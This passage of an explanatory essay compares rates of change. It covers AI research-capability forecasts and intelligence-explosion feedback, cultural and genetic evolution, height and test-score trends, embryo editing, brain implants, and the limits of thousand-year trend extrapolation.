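Naam's larger objection is that AI does much worse at real research work than at METR's tasks. OpenAI and Google have published data, also self-reported, on how often AI succeeds at tasks of different lengths inside the companies. Naam uses this data to calculate an 80 percent horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's data are 41 and 33 times as long.

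A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If both horizons doubled every four months, real work would stay about 20 months behind the tests, but both would still grow exponentially. Naam's case that the trend is misleading therefore depends on his claim that the gap is widening. In September he interpreted OpenAI's figures for January to July 2026 as flat, whereas a horizon that doubled every four months would have almost tripled in that time. In November he found that the horizon had grown much more slowly than the trend from June to October.

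June to October is only long enough for one doubling at that rate, so the flat months before it are better evidence. But researchers choose which tasks to give AI, and they may give better models harder problems that take just as long. The success rate can then stay the same even as the models improve. METR avoids this by giving every model the same tasks. OpenAI could do the same by running its newest model on a sample of its January tasks.

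Epoch AI has tested six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard expected of an employee, not even the two that lead the ECI. This supports Naam's view of how capable the models are today, but a single round of tests cannot show how fast they are improving.

### When the feedback would sustain itself

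Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. The loops could fall short even if AI speeds up research a lot, because new improvements also become harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues showed for other fields.

Suppose each doubling of AI's ability makes research 20 percent faster, but the next doubling takes 50 percent more research. If the first doubling takes four months, the second takes five and the third more than six. AI speeds up the research, but progress still slows unless companies keep adding chips and staff. If each doubling instead made research twice as fast, the doublings would take 4, 3 and then 2¼ months, and growth would be hyperbolic.

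Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within a year. For that to happen, AI must speed up research by more than the increasing difficulty of research slows it down. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. But it was not confident in this, and had changed its assessment several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks, along with other material.

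## How fast human bodies and cultures change

Biologists have long measured how fast animals change shape, and archaeologists have used the same unit to measure change in arrowheads, pots and houses. Since about 2015, geneticists have also been able to track human gene variants over thousands of years using DNA from skeletons.

### Measuring a beak and a pot in the same unit

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed the darwin in 1949 as a unit for how fast the size of a body part changes:

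rate in darwins = ln(x₂/x₁) / t

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the start and end, and t is the time between them in millions of years. One darwin is growth or shrinkage by a factor of e, about 2.718, in a million years. If the average beak in a bird population lengthens from 10 to 10.1 millimetres in ten years, it is changing at about 1,000 darwins.

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 in animals. The artefacts, mostly from North America, include stone points, cooking pots, clay pipes and window glass, and the animals include living populations and fossils. The artefacts changed at an average of 4,709 darwins and the animals at 3,187, but these averages mean little because measured rates fall as the interval between measurements gets longer.

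Reversals are one reason that measured rates of change are lower over longer intervals. Suppose potters make their pots 10 percent thicker over fifty years and then return to the old thickness over the next fifty. An archaeologist with pots from every fifty years will calculate a rate of about 1,900 darwins for each period, while one with only the oldest and newest pots will calculate zero. Limits on shape have a similar effect. An arrowhead can only get so long before it is useless, and dividing that limited change by a longer time gives a lower rate.

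Perreault therefore fitted one line for artefacts and another for animals, each relating the rate of change to the interval over which it was measured. The table shows the rates from those lines, with the total change in brackets. The last column shows a quantity that doubles every two years, as transistor counts did for decades.

| Interval | Animal bodies (darwins) | Artefacts (darwins) | Doubling every two years (darwins) |
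| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 14,700 (1.5%) | 22,000 (2.2%) | 347,000 (41%) |
| 100 years | 375 (4%) | 1,380 (15%) | 347,000 (10¹⁵ times) |
| 1,000 years | 61 (6%) | 349 (42%) | 347,000 (10¹⁵⁰ times) |

Over a thousand years, an animal's body typically changes by a factor of 1.06 and an artefact by a factor of 1.42. A transistor count that doubles every two years changes by a factor of 1.41 in a single year. Its rate is the same over any interval, because steady exponential growth never reverses or reaches a limit. The gap between the transistor count and everything else in the table therefore depends heavily on the interval. The transistor count changes about 16 times as fast as the artefacts over one year, and about 1,000 times as fast over a thousand years.

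A few artefacts changed even faster for a short time. The highest rate in Perreault's data, for iron and steel arrowheads from Saskatchewan, is almost 615,000 darwins. If a 5-centimetre arrowhead had kept growing at that rate, it would have been more than 20 metres long within ten years.

Archaeologists can usually date recent objects more closely, so they measure recent change over shorter intervals, which makes it look faster than ancient change. In Perreault's data, rates of change are about 44 percent lower for artefacts ten times as old. He thinks this bias explains at least part of the apparent acceleration in the archaeological record. Lists of historical milestones probably have a similar bias, but nobody has measured it there.

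Perreault measured the dimensions of objects, which can change slowly while performance improves enormously, so his method would miss most of the progress in computing. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, was about 3.5 millimetres across and had 2,300 transistors. Each half of Nvidia's 2024 Blackwell processor is about 28 millimetres across and has 104 billion transistors. The width of chips therefore changed at about 39,000 darwins, and the number of transistors at about 333,000.

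He also doubted that his results apply to social norms, institutions or the performance of information technology. Even for objects, he probably underestimated the fastest changes, because he used only series that seemed continuous. He did this because when a new style of pot appears suddenly, archaeologists often cannot tell whether the local potters changed their habits or other people moved in.

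### Songs, novels and moths

In 2020 Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and their colleagues measured how fast more recent culture changed. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they used 17,094 songs from the American charts, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 clinical articles from the *British Medical Journal*. Each collection covered about half a century. They scored every item on many traits, such as loud guitars in a song, a car's engine power or the amount of grief in a novel. These traits changed about as fast as the bodies of Darwin's finches, two species of moth and a snail.

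Leroi's explanation is that audiences like what they already know. Guitar rock goes out of fashion, sounds fresh again a few years later and returns to the charts, so pop music changes a lot from year to year but little over fifty years. The paper itself, quoted in Cosmos' *Modern culture actually isn’t evolving that quickly*, attributes the lack of long-term change to "some constraining force".

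Even with this result, culture may change much faster than human bodies. Biologists had studied these animals because they hoped to see them evolve within decades, and Lambert's team considered their rates of evolution close to the upper limit for living things. Perreault said in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) that such animals have a new generation about every year. A human generation takes almost thirty years. If humans evolved as much per generation as moths do, songs that changed as fast as the moths would still change almost thirty times as fast as human bodies.

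Leroi agreed that even his slowest objects evolve faster than human biology. He defended the comparison by arguing that a hit song inspires new songs after about a year, so songs and moths have generations of similar length. Both choices are reasonable, but Perreault's is more useful for comparing culture with human bodies.

Lambert and colleagues left out computers and phones because they could not get suitable data, and Leroi expects that these would have changed very fast. They also measured what medical articles were about, not how well treatments worked. A journal that discussed heart attacks as often in 2008 as in 1960 would show no change on that measure, although far more patients survived them. The study is therefore good evidence that tastes and topics are stable, but it did not measure the kind of progress Kurzweil writes about.

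### Selection since the last ice age

Geneticists have detected many evolutionary changes in human DNA from the last ten thousand years, a period in which Hawking had thought there were no detectable changes. Hawks, Wang and colleagues (2007), in *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution*, searched the DNA of living people for young variants that had spread faster than chance could explain. They found hundreds from the last 40,000 years and asked whether human evolution could always have been this fast.

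When a helpful genetic variant spreads, it carries the neighbouring stretch of DNA with it and wipes out other versions of that stretch. If variants had always spread at the recent rate, people today would have at most a tenth of their actual genetic variation. Hawks and colleagues concluded that selection had sped up. Hawks estimated that the rate over the last 5,000 years was roughly 100 times higher than in any other period of human evolution, according to a university news article by Mattmiller (2007).

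They gave two reasons. Farming, new climates and new diseases changed which genetic variants were useful, and a larger population produced more mutations. The second reason resembles Kremer's model of economic growth, in which a larger population produces more useful ideas.

DNA from living people mostly reveals new variants under strong selection. Ancient DNA can show smaller changes, including changes in old variants. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 18,000 years, together with 6,438 modern people. For each of 9.7 million variants, they tested whether when people lived helped to predict how common the variant was, after allowing for how closely everyone was related. This correction matters because large migrations can change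 the frequency of a variant that has no effect on survival.

They found 479 places in the genome where they put the probability of selection above 99 percent. At these places, the selection coefficient, which measures a variant's reproductive advantage or disadvantage, had a median size of 0.86 percent. The rarer variant had a median frequency of 13 percent.

These figures show how fast a typical selected variant spreads. Akbari and colleagues' model is

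ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + s·t

where p is the variant's frequency, a is a constant, s is the selection coefficient and t is the time in units of two generations. They assume 29 years per generation, so one unit is 58 years and a thousand years is 17.2 units. Over that time, s·t is 0.0086 × 17.2, or 0.148, which multiplies the variant's odds by 1.16. A frequency of 13 percent means odds of 0.149. These rise to 0.173, which is a frequency of 14.8 percent.

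A typical favoured variant would therefore rise from 13 to about 15 percent in a thousand years, and to about 40 percent in ten thousand. Under constant selection, its odds grow exponentially, doubling about every 4,700 years. One of the fastest variants, which greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease, rose from almost zero to about 20 percent in 4,000 years, with its odds doubling about every 900 years.

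### Whether evolution has sped up

Selection often changed direction. One variant makes people with two copies very likely to develop tuberculosis. Its frequency rose from almost zero to about 9 percent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 percent, perhaps because different diseases became common. Measured over the whole 9,000 years, it has barely changed. Gene variants, like Perreault's pots, can therefore appear to change faster when measured over shorter intervals.

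These reversals also complicate the claim that evolution has accelerated. If hundreds of variants had been under constant selection for tens of thousands of years, many would by now be universal in one population and absent in another. Geneticists know of only a handful of such variants. Akbari and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that selection on each variant kept changing, so few became universal. Their other explanation is that selection became stronger as people took up farming and lived closer together.

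In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, Hawks says the new results confirm his 2007 model. They support it in part, since selection on variants that affect immunity was stronger in the Bronze Age than before farming. But if reversals explain most of the missing differences, selection could have been almost as common 50,000 years ago. Researchers would need many more genomes from before farming to decide between the explanations.

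Both sides of that question concern selection, which caused only about 2 percent of the changes in variant frequencies that Akbari and colleagues measured. Migration and chance can change a population much faster. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 13 percent in a region and 50 percent among newcomers, who make up a fifth of the next generation's parents. Its frequency in the region rises to about 20 percent in one generation, while selection of median strength would take some 3,600 years to produce the same rise. Selection can then act on the variants the newcomers brought. *Admixture-enabled selection for rapid adaptive evolution in the Americas* describes how mixing lets useful variants skip the slow stage in which they are still rare. However, migration does not add new variants to the species.

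### Scores built from many genes

Most human traits depend on thousands of genetic variants, each with a tiny effect. Geneticists add up these effects into a polygenic score, which partly predicts how people living today differ in a trait. Akbari and colleagues calculated these scores for ancient people and measured how the average changed over time.

The score for body fat fell by 1.04 standard deviations in ten thousand years, or about a tenth of a standard deviation per thousand years. After another thousand years at that rate, the average score would be at about the 46th percentile of today's scores. If the score explained 10 percent of the variation in body fat between people, body fat itself would fall by only about 0.03 standard deviations in that time.

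The most disputed result concerns a polygenic score based on genetic variants that are associated today with higher intelligence test scores. The score rose by 0.74 standard deviations over ten thousand years, an average of about 0.07 per thousand years. But most of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago, and the trend has since approached zero. In Iceland, selection lowered a related score for years of schooling over the last century.

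Akbari and colleagues warn against reading the result as a history of intelligence. Nobody could have taken such a test in a society without writing. Many of the test-related variants also lower the risk factors for diabetes, so selection may have favoured a healthier metabolism and affected these variants only as a side effect. Akbari and colleagues found no selection on variants linked to brain volume.

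Some people ignored these warnings. Nine days after the team posted an early version in 2024, a writer for an online magazine claimed that hunter-gatherers had been "much duller than the farmers", according to Anthropology.net's *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026). The article argues that the best checks in genetics, such as comparisons within families, count against genetic explanations of differences in test scores between racial groups.

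Hawks's criticism applies to every trait. Geneticists calculate the scores from living people. In them, a variant that doesn't affect a trait often still predicts it, because it usually occurs next to the variant that does. In an ancient population the two may not have occurred together, in which case the score means little. He also points out that the method assumes constant selection, so it can miss variants whose effects changed.

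Hidden differences in ancestry can also distort a score. If people in one part of Europe are taller and also carry a certain variant, researchers may wrongly conclude that the variant adds to height. Akbari and colleagues checked for this by using variants identified in East Asians, whose ancestry differences are unrelated to those among Europeans. The schooling result held up clearly in this check, but only weakly in studies of families, because those studies are small.

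An independent study supports some of Akbari and colleagues' findings and conflicts with others. In *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026) examined 7,244 people from five regions of the world and found 31 places in the genome under selection, 24 of them in Europe. They attribute their lower count mainly to different thresholds for significance. They think many more variants with selection coefficients below 1 percent were probably under selection, but consider it an open question how accurately anyone can identify them. The median variant in Akbari and colleagues' study has a coefficient below 1 percent.

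The two teams also disagree about body shape. Akbari and colleagues found that the score for waist-to-hip ratio fell by three-quarters of a standard deviation in ten thousand years. Colbran and colleagues found that selection had kept this ratio stable in women, both in Europe and elsewhere. Colbran's team used a different test and was not replying to Akbari's, so the conflict may come from the methods. Until someone resolves it, single variants with large effects are better evidence of recent evolution than the scores. But both studies clearly show that change was slow. Even the largest shift Akbari and colleagues highlight, in the score for light skin, was less than two standard deviations in ten thousand years.

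### Height and test scores

Human bodies can also change without any change in genes. In 2016 the NCD Risk Factor Collaboration estimated that South Korean women born in 1996 averaged 162 centimetres tall, about 20 centimetres more than those born in 1896. The likely causes are better food and less childhood disease, since a century is only three or four generations, probably too few for genetic change to explain the difference. Akbari and colleagues found no significant selection on the genetic score for height over ten thousand years, after correcting for migration and ancestry.

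Korean women's height increased at a rate of about 1,300 darwins. On Perreault's lines, the typical rate over a century is 1,380 darwins for artefacts and 375 for animals, so their height changed about as fast as a typical artefact. Human bodies can therefore change substantially within a century, even if human genes barely do. Genes and bodies can also change in opposite directions. The genetic score for body fat has been falling for thousands of years, yet the share of adults with obesity has more than doubled worldwide since 1990.

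Intelligence test scores also rose. The political scientist James Flynn showed in 1984 that Americans had gained almost 14 points between 1932 and 1978, or about 3 points a decade. Researchers later found similar gains in many other countries and named the pattern the Flynn effect. These tests have a standard deviation of 15 points, so Americans gained about a fifth of a standard deviation each decade, more than the genetic score rose, on average, every two thousand years.

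Longer schooling explains part of the rise. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raises test scores by 1 to 5 points. Better health and smaller families may have helped too. But Flynn did not believe that people had become that much more intelligent. Gains were largest on puzzles with abstract shapes, and he thought modern schools and jobs had taught people to think in abstract categories. The scores can't mean the same thing in every period, because the average American of 1900 would then count as intellectually disabled today.

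Both trends have since slowed or reversed in some rich countries. Dutch men born in 2001 are about a centimetre shorter than those born in 1980. Norwegian conscripts' test scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and fell for those born later. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found the same rise and fall among brothers in the same families, so it cannot be explained by some kinds of families having more children than before. These trends look more like S-curves than exponentials, since good food and schooling let people reach a potential they mostly already had. Where children still lack both, another century of rapid change is possible.

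### Selecting and editing embryos

People could also try to change the genes themselves. Hawking expected some to do so whatever the law said, and a few have started.

Couples who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) can have several embryos tested and choose which one to implant. Clinics have long screened for single-gene diseases. By 2025 several American companies, including Orchid and Nucleus Genomics, also sold polygenic scores for embryos. In 2024 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics had advised against using these scores in clinics, because nobody had shown that they benefit patients.

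The expected gains from choosing embryos by genetic score are still small. Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add an average of about 2.5 centimetres of height or about 2.5 points on an intelligence test. Better genetic scores have since raised such estimates, but many couples have fewer than ten usable embryos. If 1 percent of parents chose embryos this way and their children gained 2.5 points, the average for all children would rise by 0.025 points. At its fastest, the Flynn effect raised the average for the whole population by 2.5 points in under a decade.

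Gene editing could in principle do more, because it can add variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. To protect them from HIV, he had tried to disable the gene CCR5, as a natural variant does. Natural selection took about 4,000 years to raise that variant's frequency from 2 to 8 percent in western Eurasia, while he tried to introduce its effect in one generation. His edits did not reproduce the natural variant, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

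A 2020 survey of national policies found that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos and none explicitly permitted them. In May 2025, several scientific societies called for a ten-year moratorium. That year, an American start-up called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding for research on embryo editing. The technology may therefore advance despite legal barriers, but safety is still a serious problem because an edit can change the wrong part of the genome or reach only some of an embryo's cells.

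Editing the cells of patients is much further along. In late 2023, British and American regulators approved Casgevy, which treats sickle-cell disease by editing a patient's blood stem cells. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby, about six months after his diagnosis, with an edit designed for his rare mutation. Such treatments can improve as quickly as other medicine does, but patients' children do not inherit the edits.

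### Brain implants

Surgeons can put implants in adults' brains, so this kind of bodily change can happen without a new generation being born. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put its first device into a person in January 2024, and about 20 people had joined its trials by early 2026. Participants have paralysis or similar conditions and use the implant to control a computer.

Implants still mostly restore abilities that healthy people already have. In 2023 a Stanford team reported that a woman who could no longer speak clearly had produced 62 words a minute through an implant, more than three times the previous record for such devices. Ordinary conversation runs at about 160 words a minute, so another doubling or two would match it. It is less clear what going beyond that would mean, since the user still has to think of what to say.

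Brain-recording technology improves exponentially, though more slowly than computer chips. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Starting from 1,000 neurons, it would take more than 180 years at that pace to reach all 86 billion in a human brain. A useful implant may need to record only a tiny fraction of them, so this figure is not a forecast of when implants will be useful. Implants also require brain surgery, which limits how many healthy people will want one.

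### Why inherited change still waits for births

Even a perfect and universally popular genetic edit would spread more slowly than software, which a company can replace on a billion phones within months. About 130 million babies are born each year in a world of 8.3 billion people. If every baby born from tomorrow had the edit, about 15 percent of people would have it after ten years, and half would have it only after three or four decades.

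Corrections would also be slow. If researchers found a better edit after ten years, they could give it to the next babies but could not easily change every cell of the children who already had the old one. Some harmful effects might appear only in middle age, after the edited people had children of their own, so careful testing would take longer than a generation.

Stem cell technology might offer a way around the generation time. Biologists have made working eggs from mouse stem cells, and several groups are trying to do the same with human cells. If they succeed, a laboratory could select the best embryo, grow new eggs and sperm from its cells, and combine them into further embryos. Each round might take months instead of 29 years. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discussed this in 2014 as a route to much larger changes than one round of selection allows. The resulting children would still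 need about twenty years to become adults.

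## Extending a trend across a thousand years

Machines improve much faster than human genes change. Some writers argue that the gap is so large that the exact rates hardly matter, and that machines will eventually overtake us if people keep improving them at any steady rate. Extending the trend across a thousand years magnifies every error in it, even though such a long period seems to make the forecast safe.

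### Whether any rate of improvement is enough

Elon Musk made the argument about video games at a technology conference in California, held from 31 May to 2 June (The Washington Times, 2016). "If you assume any rate of improvement at all," he said, games will become indistinguishable from reality. He added that this would happen even if progress became a thousand times slower, since we could wait 10,000 years (Gizmodo, *Elon Musk*). He concluded that we are probably living in a simulation.

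The writer and neuroscientist Sam Harris applied the same reasoning to intelligence in his June 2016 TED talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?* (Harris, 2016). He argued that AI will surpass us if three assumptions hold: intelligence is information processing in physical systems, people will keep improving their machines, and human intelligence is nowhere near the highest possible. He did not think progress had to be exponential, saying that "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone".

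Musk's own numbers show that the rate matters. Ten thousand years at a thousandth of the speed produce as much progress as ten years at full speed, so he was in effect predicting games indistinguishable from reality after ten more years at the 2016 pace. Those ten years have passed, and players can still tell games from reality. He could reply that graphics improved more slowly after 2016, or choose a longer period, but then his conclusion would depend on how much improvement is still needed.

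A system can improve forever and still stay below a fixed level. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) describes an AI system whose every improvement is half the size of the last. If it starts at 100 and first gains 50, it reaches 150, then 175, then 187.5, but never 200. Other shrinking gains can add up without limit, but extremely slowly. If a system starts at 100 and each step adds 10 divided by the step number (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), it needs more than 12,000 steps to reach 200.

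"Any rate" therefore has to mean a percentage rate that never falls below some minimum. The argument's strength is that this minimum can be very low. At 0.7 percent a year, machines would become about a thousand times better in a thousand years.

A more formal version of the argument has the same gap. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017), a reply to Walsh, cites the philosopher David Chalmers's argument that if every AI system can produce a slightly more capable one, enough generations will lead to superintelligence. This works only if each system improves on the last by at least a fixed proportion, which Chalmers assumes. Yampolskiy expects diminishing returns once researchers have made the easy improvements.

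Walsh also argued in 2016 that people, not the algorithms themselves, had made every improvement to deep learning. That claim is now out of date, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists cases in which AI designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices and helped write the code for new AI systems. Such help makes it less likely that gains will shrink as fast as in Walsh's example, though it doesn't guarantee a minimum rate of improvement.

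### Ceilings and permanent stops

The argument also assumes that machines won't hit a ceiling before they reach the required level. If that level is human ability, the assumption is safe. Brains are physical objects, so human intelligence is physically possible, and chess programs already play far better than the best humans. In 2016 Walsh also expected machines to surpass human intelligence in 30 or 40 years, and disputed only that their intelligence would then grow exponentially.

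It is much less clear how far above human intelligence the limit is. Harris argues that because circuits work about a million times faster than the biochemistry of the brain, a machine no smarter than a team of researchers could do 20,000 years of their work in a week. But this compares the speed of single components, and a program may need far more steps than a brain to reach the same result. Walsh adds that speed is not the same as intelligence, since a faster-thinking dog would still be unlikely to play chess. He sees no reason to think human intelligence is either close to the limit or far below it.

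Harris's remaining assumption is that nothing stops progress permanently. He thinks only the destruction of civilisation could stop it, for example by a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid. Even a small yearly chance of such an event matters if progress is slow, because progress then has to continue for longer to reach its goal. With a chance of 0.1 percent a year, progress has a 90 percent chance of lasting a century, a 37 percent chance of lasting a thousand years, and almost no chance of lasting Musk's 10,000 years.

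Progress can also stop without a catastrophe. Nobody has broken the official airspeed record since 1976, because few people wanted to pay for faster aircraft. Harris argues that intelligence is too valuable to abandon. That is plausible for a few decades, but over a thousand years it requires every generation, under every form of government, to agree that it is.

In 1983, the computer scientist Vernor Vinge went further than Harris and called the singularity inevitable. According to Fisher and Severini, the philosopher Nick Bostrom later argued instead that it depends on current trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. Bostrom thinks both conditions are likely but neither is guaranteed. His version is easier to defend because it doesn't treat the singularity as certain.

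### What compounding does to a small error

The any-rate argument requires only a minimum rate of progress, but forecasting how rich or capable people will be in a thousand years requires an exact rate.

| Growth a year | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.7 times | 21,000 times |
| 2% | 7.2 times | 400 million times |
| 3% | 19 times | 7 trillion times |

The highest figure is seven times the lowest after a century and more than 300 million times the lowest after a thousand years. Economists revise their estimates of last year's growth by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Over a thousand years, an error of a tenth of a point, say 2.1 percent instead of 2, changes the result by a factor of 2.7.

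The average world income is now very roughly $20,000 a year. If it had grown by 2 percent a year for the past thousand years, the average person in the early eleventh century would have lived on less than a hundredth of a cent a year. Growth at modern rates must therefore be recent, and someone in 1026 who extended the trend of their own time would have predicted almost none of the growth that followed.

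The shape of the curve matters as much as the rate. Ord uses the same growth equation as the population models, dA/dt = k·A^r, where A is the level of ability or technology and r replaces 1 + b. In every case in the table, A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate equivalent to 2 percent a year.

| r | After 50 years | After 1,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (linear) | 2.0 | 21 |
| 0.5 (quadratic) | 2.2 | 120 |
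| 0.99 | 2.68 | 70 million |
| 1 (exponential) | 2.69 | 400 million |
| 1.01 | 2.70 | 3.8 billion |
| 1.55 | 4.2 | none (infinite after 92 years) |

Setting r to 0.99 or 1.01 gives results within about 1 percent of each other after fifty years, but the results differ by a factor of 55 after a thousand. No record of prices or output is accurate enough to distinguish the two values over fifty years. Tsai and colleagues note that trend extrapolation succeeds only if the forecaster chooses a suitable curve, but nobody can choose one precisely enough for a thousand-year forecast.

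### How forecast errors grow

Farmer and Lafond calculated how quickly forecasts of technology costs should become less accurate, then tested this against real costs. In their basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed amount, the trend, plus a random shock. The shocks have a standard deviation of K, and their effects last, so if a shortage raises a product's cost by 10 percent, later changes start from that higher level.

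A forecast for τ years ahead has two sources of error. The shocks over those years add up and contribute a variance of K²τ. The forecaster also has to estimate the trend from m past yearly changes, and that estimate has a variance of K²/m. An error in the trend repeats every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. Together these give

variance of the forecast error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

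If K is 0.1, meaning shocks of roughly 10 percent a year, a trend estimated from fifty years of data has a standard error of 0.1/√50, or 1.4 percentage points a year. That is tolerable for a ten-year forecast, but over a thousand years it adds up to 14.1 in natural logarithms, a factor of about 1.4 million.

A model in which one year's shock partly carries over into the next year's change fits Farmer and Lafond's data better. The last column below includes this effect, at the strength that best matched the errors they observed. Each figure is one standard deviation, expressed as a factor, so a value of 2 means the real cost has roughly a two-in-three chance of being between half and double the forecast.

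| Years ahead | Shocks alone | Shocks and trend error | With shocks that carry over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 5.7 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 2 million | 430 million |

In the basic model, uncertainty about the trend accounts for 95 percent of the variance at a thousand years. The figure of 2 million applies if the forecaster knows K exactly, and it rises to about 2.7 million if the forecaster has to estimate K from the same fifty years.

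Even a thousand years of yearly records would only reduce the basic error to a factor of almost 90. The only record in this comparison close to that length is Kott and colleagues' data on eight centuries of small arms, which is based on a score designed to look regular.

Farmer and Lafond tested their method on past data, basing each forecast on only six years of costs. They made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years for 53 technologies, and the errors grew about as fast as the formula predicts. The results barely changed when they included every forecast their data allowed, up to 73 years ahead. However, very few of their records were long enough for the longest forecasts, and a thousand years is almost fourteen times the length of the longest forecast.

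Even the factor of 430 million is probably too small, because the model assumes that the trend never changes. Farmer and Lafond report some clear breaks in their data and suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for periods of fifty years or less. When they forecast more than about eleven years ahead, progress tended to be somewhat slower than predicted, although they had less data for these longer forecasts.

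They also left out 13 of their 66 technologies because the costs had not clearly fallen. One of these was nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. The price of coal, which they discuss separately, has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no long-term trend. A forecaster choosing a technology to follow for a thousand years would not know in advance whether its cost would fall.

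A forecast can have a small calculated error and still be bad, as American milk shows. Its cost fell by about 2 percent a year over 79 years, with shocks of about 2 percent, so the basic formula gives an error of only about a factor of ten after a thousand years. But the forecast itself, which doesn't account for the land, feed and labour needed to produce a litre, is that milk will become roughly 500 million times cheaper.

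### Where physics sets a ceiling

We can use physical limits to rule out some futures without predicting the path to them. The physicist Tom Murphy applied this reasoning to energy in *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011). He found that American energy use had grown by 2.9 percent a year since 1650, but he used 2.3 percent in his calculations, which conveniently gives a tenfold increase each century.

The world now uses about 18 trillion watts of power, according to UC San Diego. If power use grew by 2.3 percent a year, in a thousand years it would be 7.5 billion times as high, or almost 800,000 times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

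| Energy use equals | Years from now at 2.3% a year |
| --- | --- |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 400 |
| The whole output of the Sun | 1,350 |
| The output of 100 billion stars like the Sun | 2,460 |

A new source such as fusion would not remove the limit on Earth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The planet can lose that heat only by radiating it into space, and its absolute temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it radiates. After 400 years, the heat from human activity would exceed the heat the Earth absorbs from the Sun. A simple calculation then gives an average surface temperature of about 85°C.

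People could move some of the activity into space, but they could not travel faster than light. If they expanded in every direction at that speed, the volume within reach would grow with the cube of time, so its annual growth rate would be 3 divided by the number of years since they set out. That is 3 percent a year after a century and 0.3 percent after a thousand years. Expansion into space therefore cannot keep physical resources growing by 2 or 3 percent a year for a thousand years.

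Computing would reach its limits sooner. Doubling every two years for a thousand years means 500 doublings, an increase by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that one kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. A current AI chip performs about 10¹⁵, so at that rate of doubling, chips would reach Lloyd's limit in about 240 years. Engineers would almost certainly have to stop much earlier, because his limit requires turning the whole kilogram into energy.

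In 2002 Lloyd also estimated that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. After 500 doublings, a single chip would have to perform far more than that every second. If the doubling time were two and a half years instead of two, a thousand years would still require 400 doublings, which would also be impossible.

### Economic growth without more energy

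An economy can grow without using more energy. The United States used slightly less energy in 2023 than in 2000, even though its economy grew by more than half. So the trend of energy use growing 2.9 percent a year, which dated from 1650, ended long before it reached any physical limit.

But efficiency has limits too. If energy use stayed constant while output grew by 2 percent a year, each unit of energy would have to produce 400 million times as much value after a thousand years. Murphy points out that lighting is already close to its theoretical maximum efficiency. Most of the growth would have to come from things that need hardly any energy, such as better designs, stories or medical knowledge.

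In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky makes a broader argument about output of every kind. He calculates that with 2 percent annual growth, the world economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years. Nobody could leave our galaxy in that time, and it probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky responds to readers who objected that creativity could keep improving people's lives without using more material. The same atoms can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, so there is no obvious shortage of new things to make, but a new arrangement adds to output only as much as people value it. Growth by a factor of 10⁷⁰ would require people to value the best arrangements unimaginably more than anything available now, which seems much harder to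 believe than a long supply of new things to make.

The argument is less decisive over a thousand years, because there would be plenty of atoms to support output 400 million times today's. With the same population, the average person would have an income of about $8 trillion a year, more than Japan's whole economy produces. That is hard to imagine, and it is unclear what it would mean, because economists use prices to compare output over time, and almost nothing on sale in 3026 would have a price today.

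Another common reaction to Karnofsky's calculation is that we don't need to think yet about a limit thousands of years away. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, he responds by taking the viewpoint of someone billions of years old. To that person, today's fast growth has only just begun, and a few centuries of it would be a brief exception between long periods of slower change. This is a good reason not to treat 2 percent growth as normal, but it doesn't help predict whether growth will end in 50 years or 5,000, or whether it will speed up first.

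### Why distant limits do not settle the next few decades

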